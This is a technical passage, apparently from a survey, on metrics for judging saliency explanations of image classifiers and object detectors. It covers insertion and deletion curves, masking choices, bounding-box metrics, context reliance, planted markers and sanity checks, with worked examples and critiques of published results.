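Gu and colleagues also report separate curves for the class score and the IoU, which show whether a low combined score comes from the label or the location. The IoU curve is a weak test by itself. On correct COCO detections by Grounding DINO, the lowest insertion AUC among the tools they compared was 0.60 for IoU and 0.26 for the class score. IoU is probably higher because a detector proposes so many boxes that one often overlaps the target even when little of the object is visible.

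Dividing by the original confidence puts detections on a common scale. Without this step, a detection with an original confidence of 0.5 would usually have a lower insertion AUC than one with 0.95, however good the ranking. The division cannot change which tool scores higher on a single detection, because both scores are divided by the same number.

The normalised AUC can exceed 1 when part of the image gives a higher confidence than the whole image over enough of the curve to make up for its low start. ReX's average on the VOC photographs reached 1.22 this way with ResNet50. With a vision transformer, Chockler and colleagues measured an average of only 0.70, so the effect depends heavily on the model.

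Since confidence cannot exceed 1, the highest possible normalised AUC is 1/c, where c is the detection's original confidence. A detection with an original confidence of 0.95 can score at most 1.05, while one with a confidence of 0.2 can score up to 5. A few low-confidence detections can therefore dominate an average. If nine detections score 0.90 each and a tenth, with an original confidence of 0.2, has a mean confidence of 0.5 along its curve, the tenth scores 2.5 and raises the mean score to 1.06. The median is safer because it stays at 0.90.

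### The dog example

The table of confidences and IoUs for tools A and B contains enough points for rough insertion curves. Assume that the detector finds no dog when nothing is visible, so that both curves start at 0. For A, the five trapezoids under the confidence curve have these areas:

0.015 + 0.033 + 0.076 + 0.164 + 0.492 = 0.780

Dividing by the original confidence of 0.80 gives 0.975. The same calculation for B, and for both tools with the confidence multiplied by the IoU, gives:

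| Score on the curve | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence, normalised | 0.975 | 0.886 |
| Confidence × IoU, normalised | 0.846 | 0.811 |

Multiplying by the IoU shrinks A's lead from about 0.09 to less than 0.04. A's first patches are enough for the detector to predict the label but give a badly placed box, so A loses most of its early advantage.

Most of the area comes from the part of the curve where the tools hardly differ. The last trapezoid, which covers the final 60 patches, accounts for 63% of A's confidence area and 68% of B's. If the researcher stops at 20 patches and divides by the largest area possible without exceeding the original confidence, A scores 0.78 and B scores 0.46 on confidence alone. With IoU included, they score 0.44 and 0.30. Stopping early makes the differences clearer, but it brings back an arbitrary cut-off.

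The confidence AUC can also depend on the level of access to the detector. B's confidences of 0.10 and 0.40 belong to candidates below the detector's reporting threshold of 0.5. If the interface returned only final detections, both would count as 0, and B's confidence AUC would fall from 0.886 to about 0.84, while A's would not change.

The range of scores is even narrower for small objects. Suppose a car's box covers 1% of the image, and its contents are both sufficient and necessary for the detection. Any ranking that puts those pixels first, in any order, gets an insertion AUC of roughly 0.99 or more and a deletion AUC of 0.01 or less. This may partly explain why Calderón-Peña and colleagues measured extreme averages of 0.98 for insertion and 0.0035 for deletion when they tested D-RISE with Faster R-CNN on the NuScenes driving videos, even though they made the maps with a coarse 4 by 4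 grid. To see differences between tools on small objects, a researcher could end the horizontal axis at a few times the area of the box.

### Is a low deletion score good?

In the RISE paper, Petsiuk and colleagues reason that removing the cause of a model's decision should force the model to change that decision. A ranking that puts the cause first will therefore have a low deletion AUC. In this sense, deletion is a graded test of necessity, and insertion is a graded test of sufficiency.

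If deletion and insertion use the same masking value, the deletion AUC of a ranking equals the insertion AUC of the reversed ranking, because deleting the top 30% of the pixels leaves the same image as inserting the bottom 70%. A random ranking should therefore score about the same on both. In Chockler and colleagues' classifier experiments, KernelSHAP's two scores were within about 0.01 of each other for every model and dataset, which is consistent with a nearly uninformative ranking.

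Chockler and colleagues argue that a good explanation need not have a low deletion AUC. They say that requiring one assumes an image contains only one explanation, or that the tool finds only one. If several parts of an image are each sufficient for the model's prediction, the model's score stays high until all of them are damaged. In their main example, the starfish photograph with four separate explanations, ReX's map had a normalised insertion AUC of 0.97, which is very good, but a deletion AUC of 0.32, which looks poor. For a photograph of a bison with a single area of interest, the deletion AUC was 0.1.

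A simplified case helps to show how far this reply goes. Suppose that a dog's head and its hindquarters each cover 10% of an image. The detector finds the dog with full confidence if either part is completely visible, and otherwise not at all. Four rankings would score approximately as follows:

| Order of the pixels | Insertion AUC | Deletion AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Head, hindquarters, background | 0.90 | 0.10 |
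| Head, background, hindquarters | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Head, then everything else at random | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Head and hindquarters alternately, then background | 0.80 | 0.00 |

If the head were the only sufficient part, the first ranking would have a deletion AUC of 0. The increase to 0.10 comes from the image and the detector, so Chockler and colleagues are right that deletion scores from different images are not directly comparable.

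But the second ranking also has a much worse deletion score than the first, on the same image and the same detector, because it puts the hindquarters below the background. The insertion score does not reflect this error. Chockler and colleagues go too far when they claim that low deletion measures the quality of the model for particular types of images, not the quality of an explanation. Their starfish and bison examples show that the image affects the score, but the ranking can affect it too.

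Results from detectors support this. On NuScenes with RT-DETR, Calderón-Peña and colleagues measured nearly equal insertion AUCs for D-RISE (0.91) and IncX (0.90), but different deletion AUCs (0.03 and 0.12). Both tools explained the same detector on the same videos, so the number of sufficient sets in the images cannot explain the difference in deletion AUC. IncX's adjusted maps seem to have lost some information about which pixels were necessary.

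Chockler and colleagues' stronger argument is that a low deletion AUC can come from a map that is close to noise outside the first explanation. The third ranking illustrates this. It contains no information about the hindquarters, yet its deletion score is as good as that of the ranking that places them correctly, because removing pixels at random soon leaves holes in every remaining part of the dog.

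The effect probably exists in real detectors too, but it is weaker than in the simplified case because they tolerate some missing pixels. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko chose smooth, blocky masks for RISE partly because changing pixels independently can cause large swings in confidence. In Chockler and colleagues' experiments on VOC with ResNet50, GradientSHAP had the lowest deletion AUC of all the tools, 0.07, but extraction from its maps needed 39% of the image to recover the label. Scattered pixels near the top of its ranking would explain both results. Averaging every map over the same grid of patches before computing the curves can reduce this advantage.

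*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), which presents a black-box tool based on a statistical measure of dependence, instead recommends deletion over insertion because deletion starts from the real image rather than an arbitrary black one. The model's first and most informative responses are therefore to images close to one it might normally see. The paper also reports that sharper maps do better on deletion, while more spread-out maps do better on insertion because they reveal useful secondary evidence sooner. Changing one tool's grid size was enough to shift its results between the two metrics.

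Each paper prefers the curve on which its own tool does well. ReX leads on insertion in many of its authors' tests but not on deletion, and the dependence-based tool leads on deletion while RISE does well on insertion. This is a good reason to report both curves, though it does not make either argument wrong. A tool with high insertion and high deletion may have found one sufficient set of pixels and missed another. Low insertion with low deletion suggests that the tool chose scattered pixels whose removal damages the image without showing what the model needs.

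### What replaces the hidden pixels

Both curves depend on artificially altered images, which are out of distribution, meaning that they differ systematically from the training data. A detector trained on ordinary photographs may respond unpredictably to a black rectangle with a few patches of a dog visible in it. When confidence falls after some pixels are removed, we can't tell from the curve whether the detector has lost evidence or is handling an unfamiliar image badly.

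The masking value can also add evidence. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko note, for example, that a classifier may label an oval region revealed on a plain background as "balloon". They therefore insert pixels onto a blurred copy of the image, which avoids sharp edges around the revealed region. For deletion, they use a constant value, because they found that a good classifier fills in the missing details of small blurred regions from the surroundings.

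RISE's insertion and deletion curves use different masking values, so they do not pass through the same images and the reversal rule above no longer applies. The blurred copy keeps the colours and rough shapes of the original, so a detector may find a blurred dog before any pixel has been revealed. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko say they chose blur partly because it produced higher scores for all methods, but higher scores don't show that a test is more accurate.

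The choice of masking colour can favour one tool over another. Suppose a detector uses both the black face and the white chest of a dog, and one tool ranks the face first while the other ranks the chest first. Masking with black changes the face little and the chest a lot, so the first tool's deletion curve falls more slowly than the second's. Masking with white reverses the result. Grey changes both areas, but a detector trained on images with grey borders may treat a grey patch as ordinary background.

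It is less clear how often this reorders tools in practice. Elisha and colleagues used black for their classifier experiments, then repeated them with Gaussian blur, uniform noise and other replacements. They report that the trends remained consistent, which is evidence that at least some rankings of tools don't depend on the masking value. But they tested only classifiers, using new metrics they proposed, and two tools with close scores could still change places even if the trend across ten methods is consistent. Repeating a comparison with a second masking value takes little extra work, since the saliency maps can stay the same.

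In partial defence of masking in general, Chockler and colleagues note that an image with a coloured patch over part of it is still valid, because a real object can stand in front of the one being classified without changing the pixels around it. This argument is convincing for the start of a deletion curve, where most of the scene is intact, but less so for the start of an insertion curve, where a single colour may cover 95% or more of the image.

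### Retraining and other corrections

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", deals with unfamiliar images by making them familiar. Researchers developed it for classifiers. It has four steps:

1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked pixels, for example the top 30%, with a fixed value in all of them.
3. Train a new model on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
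4. Repeat with other percentages, and with pixels chosen at random.

If accuracy falls more than it does when random pixels are removed, the pixels chosen by the explanation carried information that the new model could not extract from the rest of the image. An unfamiliar masking value can't explain the drop, because the new model was trained on images that contained it.

However, the saliency maps explain the original model, not the new one. Suppose a detector recognises dogs by their heads, and a tool correctly ranks the heads first. After the heads are removed, a new detector can learn to use the hindquarters and be just as accurate, so ROAR would give a faithful explanation a poor score. ROAR measures how much information about the class the pixels hold in the dataset, which may differ from how much one trained model relied on them.

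The shape of the removed area can also reveal the correct answer. If a tool marks the whole dog, removal leaves a dog-shaped hole, and the new model can learn to recognise the hole. The same concern applies to the networks that Carter and colleagues trained on pixel subsets. The problem is worse for detectors, because the hole's outline shows where the box is as well as giving a clue to the label.

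ROAR takes too much computing time for many comparisons. D-RISE needed about 70 seconds per image with YOLOv3, and at that rate, maps for 100,000 training images would take 81 days on one graphics card. ROAR then requires training a separate detector for each combination of tool and percentage, and preferably several, since two training runs on the same data can give different results.

A later correction, ROAD ("remove and debias"), evaluates the original model without retraining it. It fills each hidden pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the outline of the hole harder to see. This works best for small or scattered gaps. If most of a dog is hidden, the fill is a smooth blur, which again doesn't look like a photograph. A generative model can paint in a more realistic background, but it may paint a new dog where the old one was, and the curve then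 depends on the generator as well as the detector.

A compromise is to fine-tune the detector once on images with random areas hidden, then use that version to test every explanation method. The masks don't come from any explanation, so their shapes can't reveal the label or the box. The fine-tuned detector may still rely on different pixels from the original. Researchers can measure how closely its detections match the original's on complete images, but two detectors can return the same boxes while relying on different pixels.

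Elisha and colleagues change the score instead of the image. An ordinary deletion curve follows one class, so it cannot distinguish a model that has become unsure of everything from one that has switched to another answer. They hide the regions that a map marks as evidence for class B over class A, and compute the area under the difference between the two probabilities:

CCS = AUC of [f_A(x_α) − f_B(x_α)]

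Here x_α is the image with the top-ranked fraction α hidden. If masking makes the classifier unsure, both probabilities become small and the difference stays near 0. The difference becomes clearly positive only if removing the evidence for B makes A more likely. For a detector, one could similarly compare the scores for "dog" and "cat" in the candidate box that best matches the original. This requires the full list of class probabilities.

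## Can the bounding box serve as the correct answer?

Some metrics measure how much of an explanation falls inside the object's bounding box, which a human annotator or the detector itself has already marked. These metrics are widely used and take little compute, because they avoid the many detector runs on altered images that insertion and deletion curves require. But they treat the box as the correct answer, so they make sense only if a good explanation should lie inside it.

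### Scoring a map against a box

The pointing game looks at a single pixel. If the highest-scoring pixel of the saliency map lies inside the reference region, the map gets a hit, and otherwise a miss. Over many detections:

pointing game = hits / (hits + misses)

A map can score a hit even if most of its highlighted area lies elsewhere. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019), a paper on classifiers, cites the criticism that the game is too forgiving. It uses an extended version that counts every pixel above a threshold as a hit or a miss. *Score-CAM* (2019), also on classifiers, instead adds up the map's scores, which it calls energy. For a saliency map H and a box B, this energy-based pointing game gives:

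energy share = (sum of H inside B) / (sum of H over the whole image)

The reference can also be a segmentation mask, which follows the object's outline. *Score-CAM* suggests that masks would be more accurate than boxes. When Petsiuk and colleagues explained YOLOv3's detections on COCO, D-RISE scored 0.97 in the pointing game with boxes and 0.85 with masks. The map's peak was therefore inside the box but not on the object in roughly one detection in eight.

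Measuring overlap with a mask requires a threshold. The researcher keeps the pixels that score above it and computes their IoU with the mask. *Angular Supervision for Visual Object Grounding in Autoregressive Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the energy share alongside mask IoU because the energy share needs no threshold.

The out-of-box share counts the highlighted pixels outside the box. Kelly and colleagues define it as a fraction of all the pixels in the image, but describe their result for Eigen-CAM, 30.5%, as a fraction of the explanation. These two fractions are equal only if the map highlights the entire image.

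### A small example

Suppose a detector finds a sink, and an explanation tool produces this map of 4 by 4 cells. The sink's box covers columns 2 and 3 of rows C and D. The tap is in row B, column 2.

| Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The highest score is on the tap, outside the box, so the pointing game records a miss. The scores inside the box add up to 13 out of a total of 20, which gives an energy share of 0.65. If the reference box extended one row higher to include the tap, the same map would get a hit and an energy share of 1.

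Four cells score at least the threshold of 3, and one of them is outside the box. That cell makes up 25% of the explanation but only 6% of the image. If the sink fills its box, the IoU between the highlighted cells and the mask is 3/5. Lowering the threshold to 2 raises the IoU to 4/5.

The energy share needs no threshold, but it depends on where the map's zero is. Adding 10 to every cell leaves the ranking of the cells unchanged but lowers the energy share from 0.65 to 0.29. Raw D-RISE maps have such an offset. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021), a paper on classifiers, first rescales each map so that its lowest value is 0, which removes the offset.

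Both games also favour large objects. A map with the same score everywhere has an energy share equal to the fraction of the image that the box covers, here 0.25. A peak placed at random has the same probability of scoring a hit. A score of 0.60 is therefore well above chance for a bird that covers 1% of the image, but no better than chance for a bus that covers 60%.

### Why should an explanation stay inside the box?

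Kelly and colleagues call it a "non-controversial" assumption that a good explanation lies inside the bounding box. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* similarly considers it reasonable to expect a dependable map to overlap the target object, and Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad treat a higher energy share as a sign of higher fidelity. The argument behind this can be set out as follows:

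1. The box contains all the information the detector needs for the detection.
2. A faithful explanation shows only what the detector needed.
3. Therefore, a good explanation lies inside the box.

The conclusion does not fully follow from the premises. If the contents of the box are sufficient, at least one minimal explanation lies inside it, because one can remove pixels until no smaller sufficient set remains. But the same detection can have other minimal explanations that lie partly outside the box, such as the tap together with the basin's front edge.

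To rule out such cases, the argument would also need the premise that no pixel outside the box belongs to any minimal explanation. This is much harder to believe than the claim that the box is enough, which is itself open to doubt.

### Do detectors need the scene around an object?

D-RISE has highlighted other context besides the tap. Petsiuk and colleagues also show a detection of skis whose map marks the ski poles, and a television that the detector labelled "microwave" because of its surroundings. They point out that comparing a map with a human mask assumes that the model uses only the object.

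D-RISE's maps are not independent evidence of what a detector used. Changing the scene around an object and rerunning the detector is a more direct test.

In *Evaluating Context for Deep Object Detectors*, Kayhan and van Gemert (2022) explain how an object's surroundings can influence its detection. R-CNN, an early detector, cuts each candidate region out of the photograph before its network processes it, so the network receives nothing from the rest of the photograph. Faster R-CNN instead cuts the regions out of a feature map, after its convolutional layers have mixed in information from a wide area. YOLO does not crop regions. The first premise is therefore close to true by design for R-CNN, but not for the detectors that followed it.

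To show how strongly surroundings can influence a network, Kayhan and van Gemert made images with a pullover or a shirt in one quarter and other items of clothing in the remaining three. In the training images, each of these two garments always had its own fixed surroundings. A small network that used the whole image, as YOLO does, was 100% accurate on test images with the same pairing. When the researchers swapped only the surroundings, its accuracy fell to 0%. A map confined to the garment would have had a perfect energy share without showing the surroundings, which caused every error.

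Results on real photographs are more mixed. Kayhan and van Gemert blacked out everything outside the annotated boxes in COCO images, then gradually revealed the surroundings. Without context, Faster R-CNN's accuracy on bottles fell by 61%, and YOLOv3's accuracy on baseball gloves, handbags and books fell by more than 65%. But YOLOv3 did better on cats, beds and giraffes without context. Both detectors were most accurate overall with 100 pixels visible on each side of the box, at 90.2% for Faster R-CNN and 87% for YOLOv3. The researchers deliberately used a loose location requirement, so these figures show little about how much context the detectors need to place a box.

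The black fill may also affect these results. *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (2026) notes that, in image retrieval, masking replaces the context rather than removing it. When Kayhan and van Gemert blacked out the objects instead of their surroundings, YOLOv3 recognised television monitors 3.5% better than in the complete images, possibly because a black rectangle resembles a switched-off television.

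In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) cut the annotated objects out of COCO images along their outlines, placed them on several kinds of new background and ran five detectors. On solid colours, the change in the number of missed objects ranged from −2.7% for YOLO26 to +42.6% for Faster R-CNN. These figures probably understate the effect of context, because each image kept all its annotated objects, so a keyboard could still have a mouse beside it.

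With photographs of natural scenes as backgrounds, misses rose by 90% to 227% for images with only one object. This larger increase does not show that the detectors needed the original scene, because an unfamiliar scene can mislead a detector as well as remove useful evidence. The solid-colour result is a better test of the first premise, and it shows that the premise still holds for most detections. If a detector had missed 20 out of 100 objects, a 42.6% increase would raise that to about 29, and it would still find the other 71.

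Comparing results on different photographs is less reliable than altering the same photographs. In *Measuring the Impact of Scene Level Objects on Object Detection*, Vonder Haar, Elvira and colleagues (2024) trained YOLOv8 to find emergency vehicles. The model found 63% of them in an ordinary test set, 83% in images that contained buildings and 56% in images that contained people. The researchers conclude that buildings contributed to the detections. But each set had only 43 images, and the vehicles photographed near buildings may have been easier to recognise.

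The clearest counterexample to the first premise comes from Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*. They noticed that YOLOv6 used features of dogs when it detected frisbees. When they removed the dog from one photograph and filled the gap with plausible background, the detector missed the frisbee, even though the frisbee itself was unchanged.

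The fill could have disturbed the detector in some other way, so Dreyer and colleagues also switched off the dog-related channels inside the network. This lowered the frisbee score by about 6% on average in images with a dog and made no significant difference in images without one. This small average effect suggests that the detector would still find most of the frisbees without the dog. For the one detection that was lost without the dog, a map confined to the frisbee's box would leave out something the detector needed.

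### Used but not needed

The first premise holds for some detections and not others, so it is better to check it each time than to assume it. This takes one extra run per detection. The researcher masks everything outside the box and checks whether the detector still makes the same detection, using the same label, IoU and confidence requirements as in extraction. If it doesn't, the box cannot serve as the correct answer for that detection. If it does, the detector did not need the pixels outside the box, which gives defenders of the metric a good reply to the examples above.

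A detector may have used an object's surroundings even if it can recognise the object without them. In Kayhan and van Gemert's experiment, Faster R-CNN recognised sinks 2% better with the surroundings blacked out, while D-RISE's average map for sinks shows high importance at the tap. These results are compatible, because a detector can become more confident when a tap is visible and still recognise the sink without one. The results come from different experiments and describe a whole class, so they don't prove that this happened for any particular sink.

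Whether highlighting the tap is a fault depends on the purpose of the explanation. If a tool returns a pixel set as a minimal explanation, and the set would be sufficient without the tap, the set should not include it. A D-RISE map ranks pixels by their influence on the output, so the tap belongs on the map if it influenced the output, but the energy share would penalise the map for including it.

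Dreyer and colleagues define a context score as the share of positive importance that falls outside the box. For a map without negative values, this equals 1 minus the energy share. They treat a high score as a sign that the model uses the background, not as a flaw in the explanation.

They also tested this interpretation by replacing or blending the backgrounds with noise, grey and random colours, and measuring how much the importance of each channel in the network changed. Channels with high context scores tended to be more sensitive to the background, with a correlation of 0.80 for YOLOv5 and 0.71 for YOLOv6. This suggests that the importance outside the box isn't just random variation. The test covered only single-channel maps made with one white-box method, so it doesn't show that scores outside the box are equally meaningful for every tool.

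### Diffuse maps and close rankings

A map can also highlight pixels outside the box because it is not specific to one object. Dreyer and colleagues describe a channel that responds to the spotted skin of giraffes. Its activations cover every giraffe in the picture, so measuring context from them gives far too high a value for any single giraffe. Eigen-CAM has a similar weakness because it makes one map for all the detections.

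The box is a good enough reference for finding nearly uniform maps. If a box covers 10% of the image and 12% of the map's energy falls inside it, the map is barely more specific than a uniform one. Reliance on context is unlikely to explain this, since few detectors would depend almost equally on every part of a scene. For a less extreme map, a researcher could check how much of the energy outside the box falls on other detected objects of the same class.

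This check only works with the box of one detection at a time. Kelly and colleagues counted the highlighted pixels that fell outside all of YOLO's boxes in the image. If bottles on a shelf fill most of the image, a map that highlights everything would have only a small share of its pixels outside the boxes, even though it doesn't explain the detection of any individual bottle.

*G-CAME* (2023), which presents a white-box tool for detectors, reports an energy share of more than 65% for its own maps and 18.4% for D-RISE. The pointing game scores are much closer, at 98% and 86%. D-RISE's maps therefore usually peak on the object but spread widely around it. Some of this spread may come from the constant offset in D-RISE's scores, which the formula in *G-CAME* does not remove. The comparison is reasonable evidence that G-CAME's maps are more concentrated than D-RISE's, but not that they are more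 faithful.

When all the maps are fairly concentrated, their ranking means even less. In *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, the proposed tool had an average energy share of 52.4% on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, and the runner-up had 51.9%. A tool could gain that half a percentage point by leaving out context that the classifier used.

Ranking explanations by this metric even gives an absurd result. A solid rectangle drawn over the bounding box by someone who never looked at the detector gets a hit and an energy share of 1, which no faithful map can beat. YO-ReX also has an out-of-box share of zero on every detection because it searches only inside the box. Dreyer and colleagues complain that ordinary heatmaps for detectors often resemble the predicted box and so add little to what the detector already reports. The inside-the-box metrics give such heatmaps high scores.

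### Whose box?

*G-CAME* uses the box that a human annotator drew as the reference, as do Gu and colleagues, while Kelly and colleagues use the box YOLO predicted.

Comparing an explanation with a human-drawn box tests its plausibility, but the score doesn't separate the detector's mistakes from the explanation tool's. Suppose a detector draws one box around a dog and its leash. A map that marks the leash correctly shows the reason for the oversized box, but it loses points because the annotated box contains only the dog.

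Gu and colleagues reduce this problem by computing both pointing games only for objects that the model detected correctly. But at the usual IoU threshold of 0.5, a predicted box can still be twice as wide as the annotated one. The restriction also leaves out the detector's errors, which are often the reason people want an explanation.

The predicted box can be used to test whether a map is specific to the detection it is supposed to explain, even when that detection is wrong. In one of Kelly and colleagues' examples, YOLO drew an accurate box around a fish and labelled it "person", with a confidence of 0.27. Fish are not among its 80 classes. An annotator would have marked no person there, so there would be no human reference. With the predicted box, a researcher could at least check that the map concentrates on the fish, but could not learn why the detector took it for a person, which is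 the more interesting question. Kelly and colleagues' explanation marked the upper part of the fish, which they think the detector mistook for red hair, but a map marking any other part of the fish would have scored just as well.

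## How can explanations be tested without a known correct answer?

When the bounding box can't serve as the correct answer, researchers can still create cases in which part of the answer is known, by planting evidence for the detector to use or adding something it should ignore. Other tests, which need no known answer, check whether an explanation changes when the detector does, whether two tools agree, or whether people prefer one explanation to another. Each test catches only some bad explanations.

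### Planted markers

Petsiuk and colleagues deliberately biased a detector. In every COCO image with a fire hydrant, they put a blue dot on the top-left corner of the hydrant's box. They marked stop signs with a yellow dot on the top-right corner. They then trained YOLOv3 on these images for 50 epochs, so it could learn to use the dots as evidence for the two classes.

On ordinary test images without dots, average precision (a standard accuracy score for detectors) fell by 10.96% for hydrants and 12.69% for stop signs, while the other classes were unaffected. This suggests, without relying on an explanation tool, that the detector had learned to use the dots.

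Petsiuk and colleagues then moved the dots. A dot far from any hydrant could cause a false hydrant detection in the background, and D-RISE's map for that detection highlighted the dot. When they moved the dot inside a hydrant's box, the predicted box became narrower, as expected if the detector had learned that the box starts at the dot. In one photograph with a yellow dot, from the supplement to the D-RISE paper, the detector labeled both a real stop sign and a blue sign below it as stop signs. D-RISE's map highlighted the dot for the blue sign but not for the real stop sign.

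However, the researchers knew what evidence they had added but not what evidence the detector used for each detection. Accuracy on unmarked images fell by only about a tenth, so the detector could still recognise most hydrants by their appearance. When a hydrant has a dot on its corner, the correct map might highlight the dot, the hydrant or both.

The paper explains one error in two different ways, which shows how difficult it is to test explanations. When the dot was moved away, the detector labelled a hydrant "bottle". The main text attributes this to the top of the hydrant, which looks like the top of a bottle. The figure caption attributes the errors shown, including this one, to the dot. Erasing the dot and running the detector again would help decide between the two explanations.

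The same check could turn the experiment into a measurement:

1. Run the biased detector on each image with the dot and again without it.
2. Keep only the detections that disappear when the dot does.
3. Count how often the peak of a tool's map falls on the dot, allowing for the coarseness of the map.
4. Repeat the count for every tool, and for randomly chosen positions.

In the cases that remain after the second step, the dot was necessary for the detection, so a map that doesn't highlight it leaves out something important. Petsiuk and colleagues published examples instead of a hit rate, and they didn't report results for Grad-CAM or plain gradients on the same images. Their experiment therefore shows that D-RISE can reveal a planted bias, but not how often or whether a white-box tool would do better.

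Dots could also test explanations of the predicted box. If the detector uses the blue dot to place the top-left corner, the dot should appear more strongly in DExT's maps for the left and top edges than in its maps for the right and bottom edges.

Even a tool with a perfect hit rate would have passed only an easy test. The dot is small, bright and always in the same place relative to the box, while the evidence a detector normally uses may be a texture spread over the whole animal. The test also requires a specially trained detector, and a tool that explains that detector well may do worse on the one an engineer wants to understand.

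### Planted objects and exhaustive search

Researchers can also plant the object itself. *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kroening and Sun, 2021) tested CET, an early version of ReX, on "Roaming Panda", a set of ImageNet photographs with a red panda added to each. The panda serves as the correct explanation for the classifier's label "red panda". A tool succeeded if its explanation had an IoU above 0.5 with the panda.

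| Tool | Successes |
|---|---|
| DeepCover | 76.7% |
| CET | 72.3% |
| Extremal | 70.7% |
| RISE | 55.8% |

Planting a red panda in an image can expose some wrong explanations, because if the classifier didn't output "red panda" before the panda was added, an explanation elsewhere in the image is probably wrong. But the IoU requirement treats every pixel of the panda as part of the correct answer. A sufficient set that covers 40% of the panda and nothing else has an IoU of 0.4, so it fails. The test therefore penalises the small explanations that CET was designed to find, and the ranking in the table may partly reflect how much of the panda each tool marks.

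For very small images, a computer can find the exact answer by trying every combination of pixels. *Explanations for Occluded Images* (2021), the conference version of the same work, compares the tool's explanations with exact answers on images of 4 by 4 pixels, which have only 2^16, or 65,536, possible pixel sets. The tool's explanations were optimal in more than 96% of cases, so its shortcuts rarely led to a worse explanation at this scale. This is weaker evidence about photographs, where the search has to pass through many more levels of division.

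The same approach would work for a detector if the researcher divided a full-size photograph into 16 patches instead of shrinking it to 16 pixels. At 14 milliseconds per run, D-RISE's speed with YOLOv3, testing all 65,536 combinations of patches would take about 15 minutes. The researcher would then know every sufficient set of patches, which of those sets are minimal, and whether revealing more patches ever undoes the detection. The method can't give fine detail, because even a grid of 5 by 5 patches would take more than five days. It could still show whether a tool's top-ranked patches belong to any minimal explanation, though the answer would hold only for the chosen masking value and definition of "the same detection".

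### Patches that should not matter

Instead of adding evidence, Chockler and colleagues added something irrelevant. They made the "Photobombing" dataset by placing black patches on ImageNet photographs where they did not change the classifier's label. A good explanation should avoid the patch, so the score is the share of the extracted pixel set that lies outside it. These are some of the results for ResNet50:

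| Tool | Set as share of image | Share of set outside patch | Share of set inside patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3% | 97% | 3% |
| KernelSHAP | 66% | 92% | 8% |
| LRP | 24% | 91% | 9% |
| LIME | 5% | 89% | 11% |
| RISE | 8% | 88% | 12% |
| Grad-CAM | 5% | 85% | 15% |

KernelSHAP comes second, although its explanations cover two thirds of the image and its insertion and deletion scores are almost equal, which suggests a nearly random ranking. Its high score makes sense once one works out what a random set would get. If the patch covers a share q of the image, a random set of pixels has on average a share q of its pixels inside the patch, whatever its size:

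expected share outside = 1 − q

The ReX paper doesn't give q, but its results allow an estimate. KernelSHAP scored 0.919 on both ResNet50 and the vision transformer and 0.918 on ConvNext, while its sets varied in average size from 66% to 38% of the image. A nearly random ranking would produce this steady score if the patches covered about 8% of the image on average. Grad-CAM also scored 0.92 on the vision transformer, where its insertion and deletion scores are close together too.

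Random sets would score about 0.92. ReX's sets contain about a third as many patch pixels as random sets of the same size. Grad-CAM's contain nearly twice as many, so its seemingly good score of 0.85 is worse than chance. KernelSHAP's 0.92 is about chance level, so it shows no ability to avoid the patch.

Large sets also score high wherever their pixels fall. The patch covers 8% of the image, so a set covering 66% has at least 88% of its pixels outside the patch, even if it includes the whole patch. A set covering 3% could lie entirely inside the patch and score 0.

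Scoring below chance does not prove that Grad-CAM's maps are misleading. The 2021 preprint *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers* describes the patches as hiding parts of the object. If an object covers 40% of the image and the whole patch lies on it, 20% of pixels chosen at random from the object's area would fall inside the patch, for a score of 0.80. A map that locates the object correctly but is too coarse to avoid the patch could therefore score lower than a map that is random over the whole image.

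The shape of an explanation also matters. Suppose a square covering 3% of the image is placed at random, and a square patch covers 8% of the image in the centre. On average, 12% of the small square will lie inside the patch, because random placements cover the centre more often than the edges, but about 70% of the time the two won't overlap at all. This makes one of the preprint's results hard to interpret. More than 60% of CET's explanations avoided the patch completely, which the preprint puts almost 20% ahead of RISE, but compact explanations can do this fairly often by chance. The best control is a randomly placed set with the same size and shape as the tool's explanation.

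The preprint compares two other tools, DeepCover and RISE. DeepCover's explanations were smaller than RISE's but overlapped the patches much more, which shows that the test adds information beyond a measurement of size.

A patch that leaves the label unchanged may also still be relevant. The classifier didn't need the pixels under the patch to assign that label, but the patch itself may have affected its confidence. Comparing the confidence with and without the patch would identify the images where this effect was small.

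Black patches have a further drawback, because black is also a common masking value. If a tool hides pixels by making them black, a black pixel in the patch looks the same whether it is hidden or revealed. Revealing it cannot help to restore the label, so a tool that searches for minimal sets will tend to leave it out. A gradient-based tool does not get this advantage. Coloured patches would make the test fairer. The ReX paper describes the patches as black in its experimental set-up but as randomly coloured in an earlier section.

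For detectors, the patch would have to leave the label unchanged and barely affect the box or confidence. Its position would also matter more. An explanation can easily exclude a patch in a far corner, and YO-ReX would do so automatically because it searches only inside the box. A patch on the object is a harder test but is more likely to move the box.

A tool can score perfectly on such a test by marking any piece of sky outside the patch. The score is useful only together with a test of sufficiency, which ReX's extracted sets pass by construction.

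### Scrambled weights

Everything a network has learned is in its weights. If a researcher replaces the weights with random numbers and an explanation stays the same, it can't have shown much about what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) turned this idea into a test for classifiers, and illustrates it with a model that has two inputs:

f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2

The gradient of this model is (w_1, w_2), so a gradient-based explanation must change when the weights do. The connection is less obvious for a deep network, so the test compares maps made before and after randomisation. One version randomises the layers cumulatively until no learned weights remain. Another randomises a single layer at a time and keeps the learned weights in all the others.

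The test addresses the concern that an explanation can look convincing even if the network has not learned to recognize the object. For example, a tool that only traces the edges in a photograph of a dog produces an outline of the dog whether or not the network can recognize dogs.

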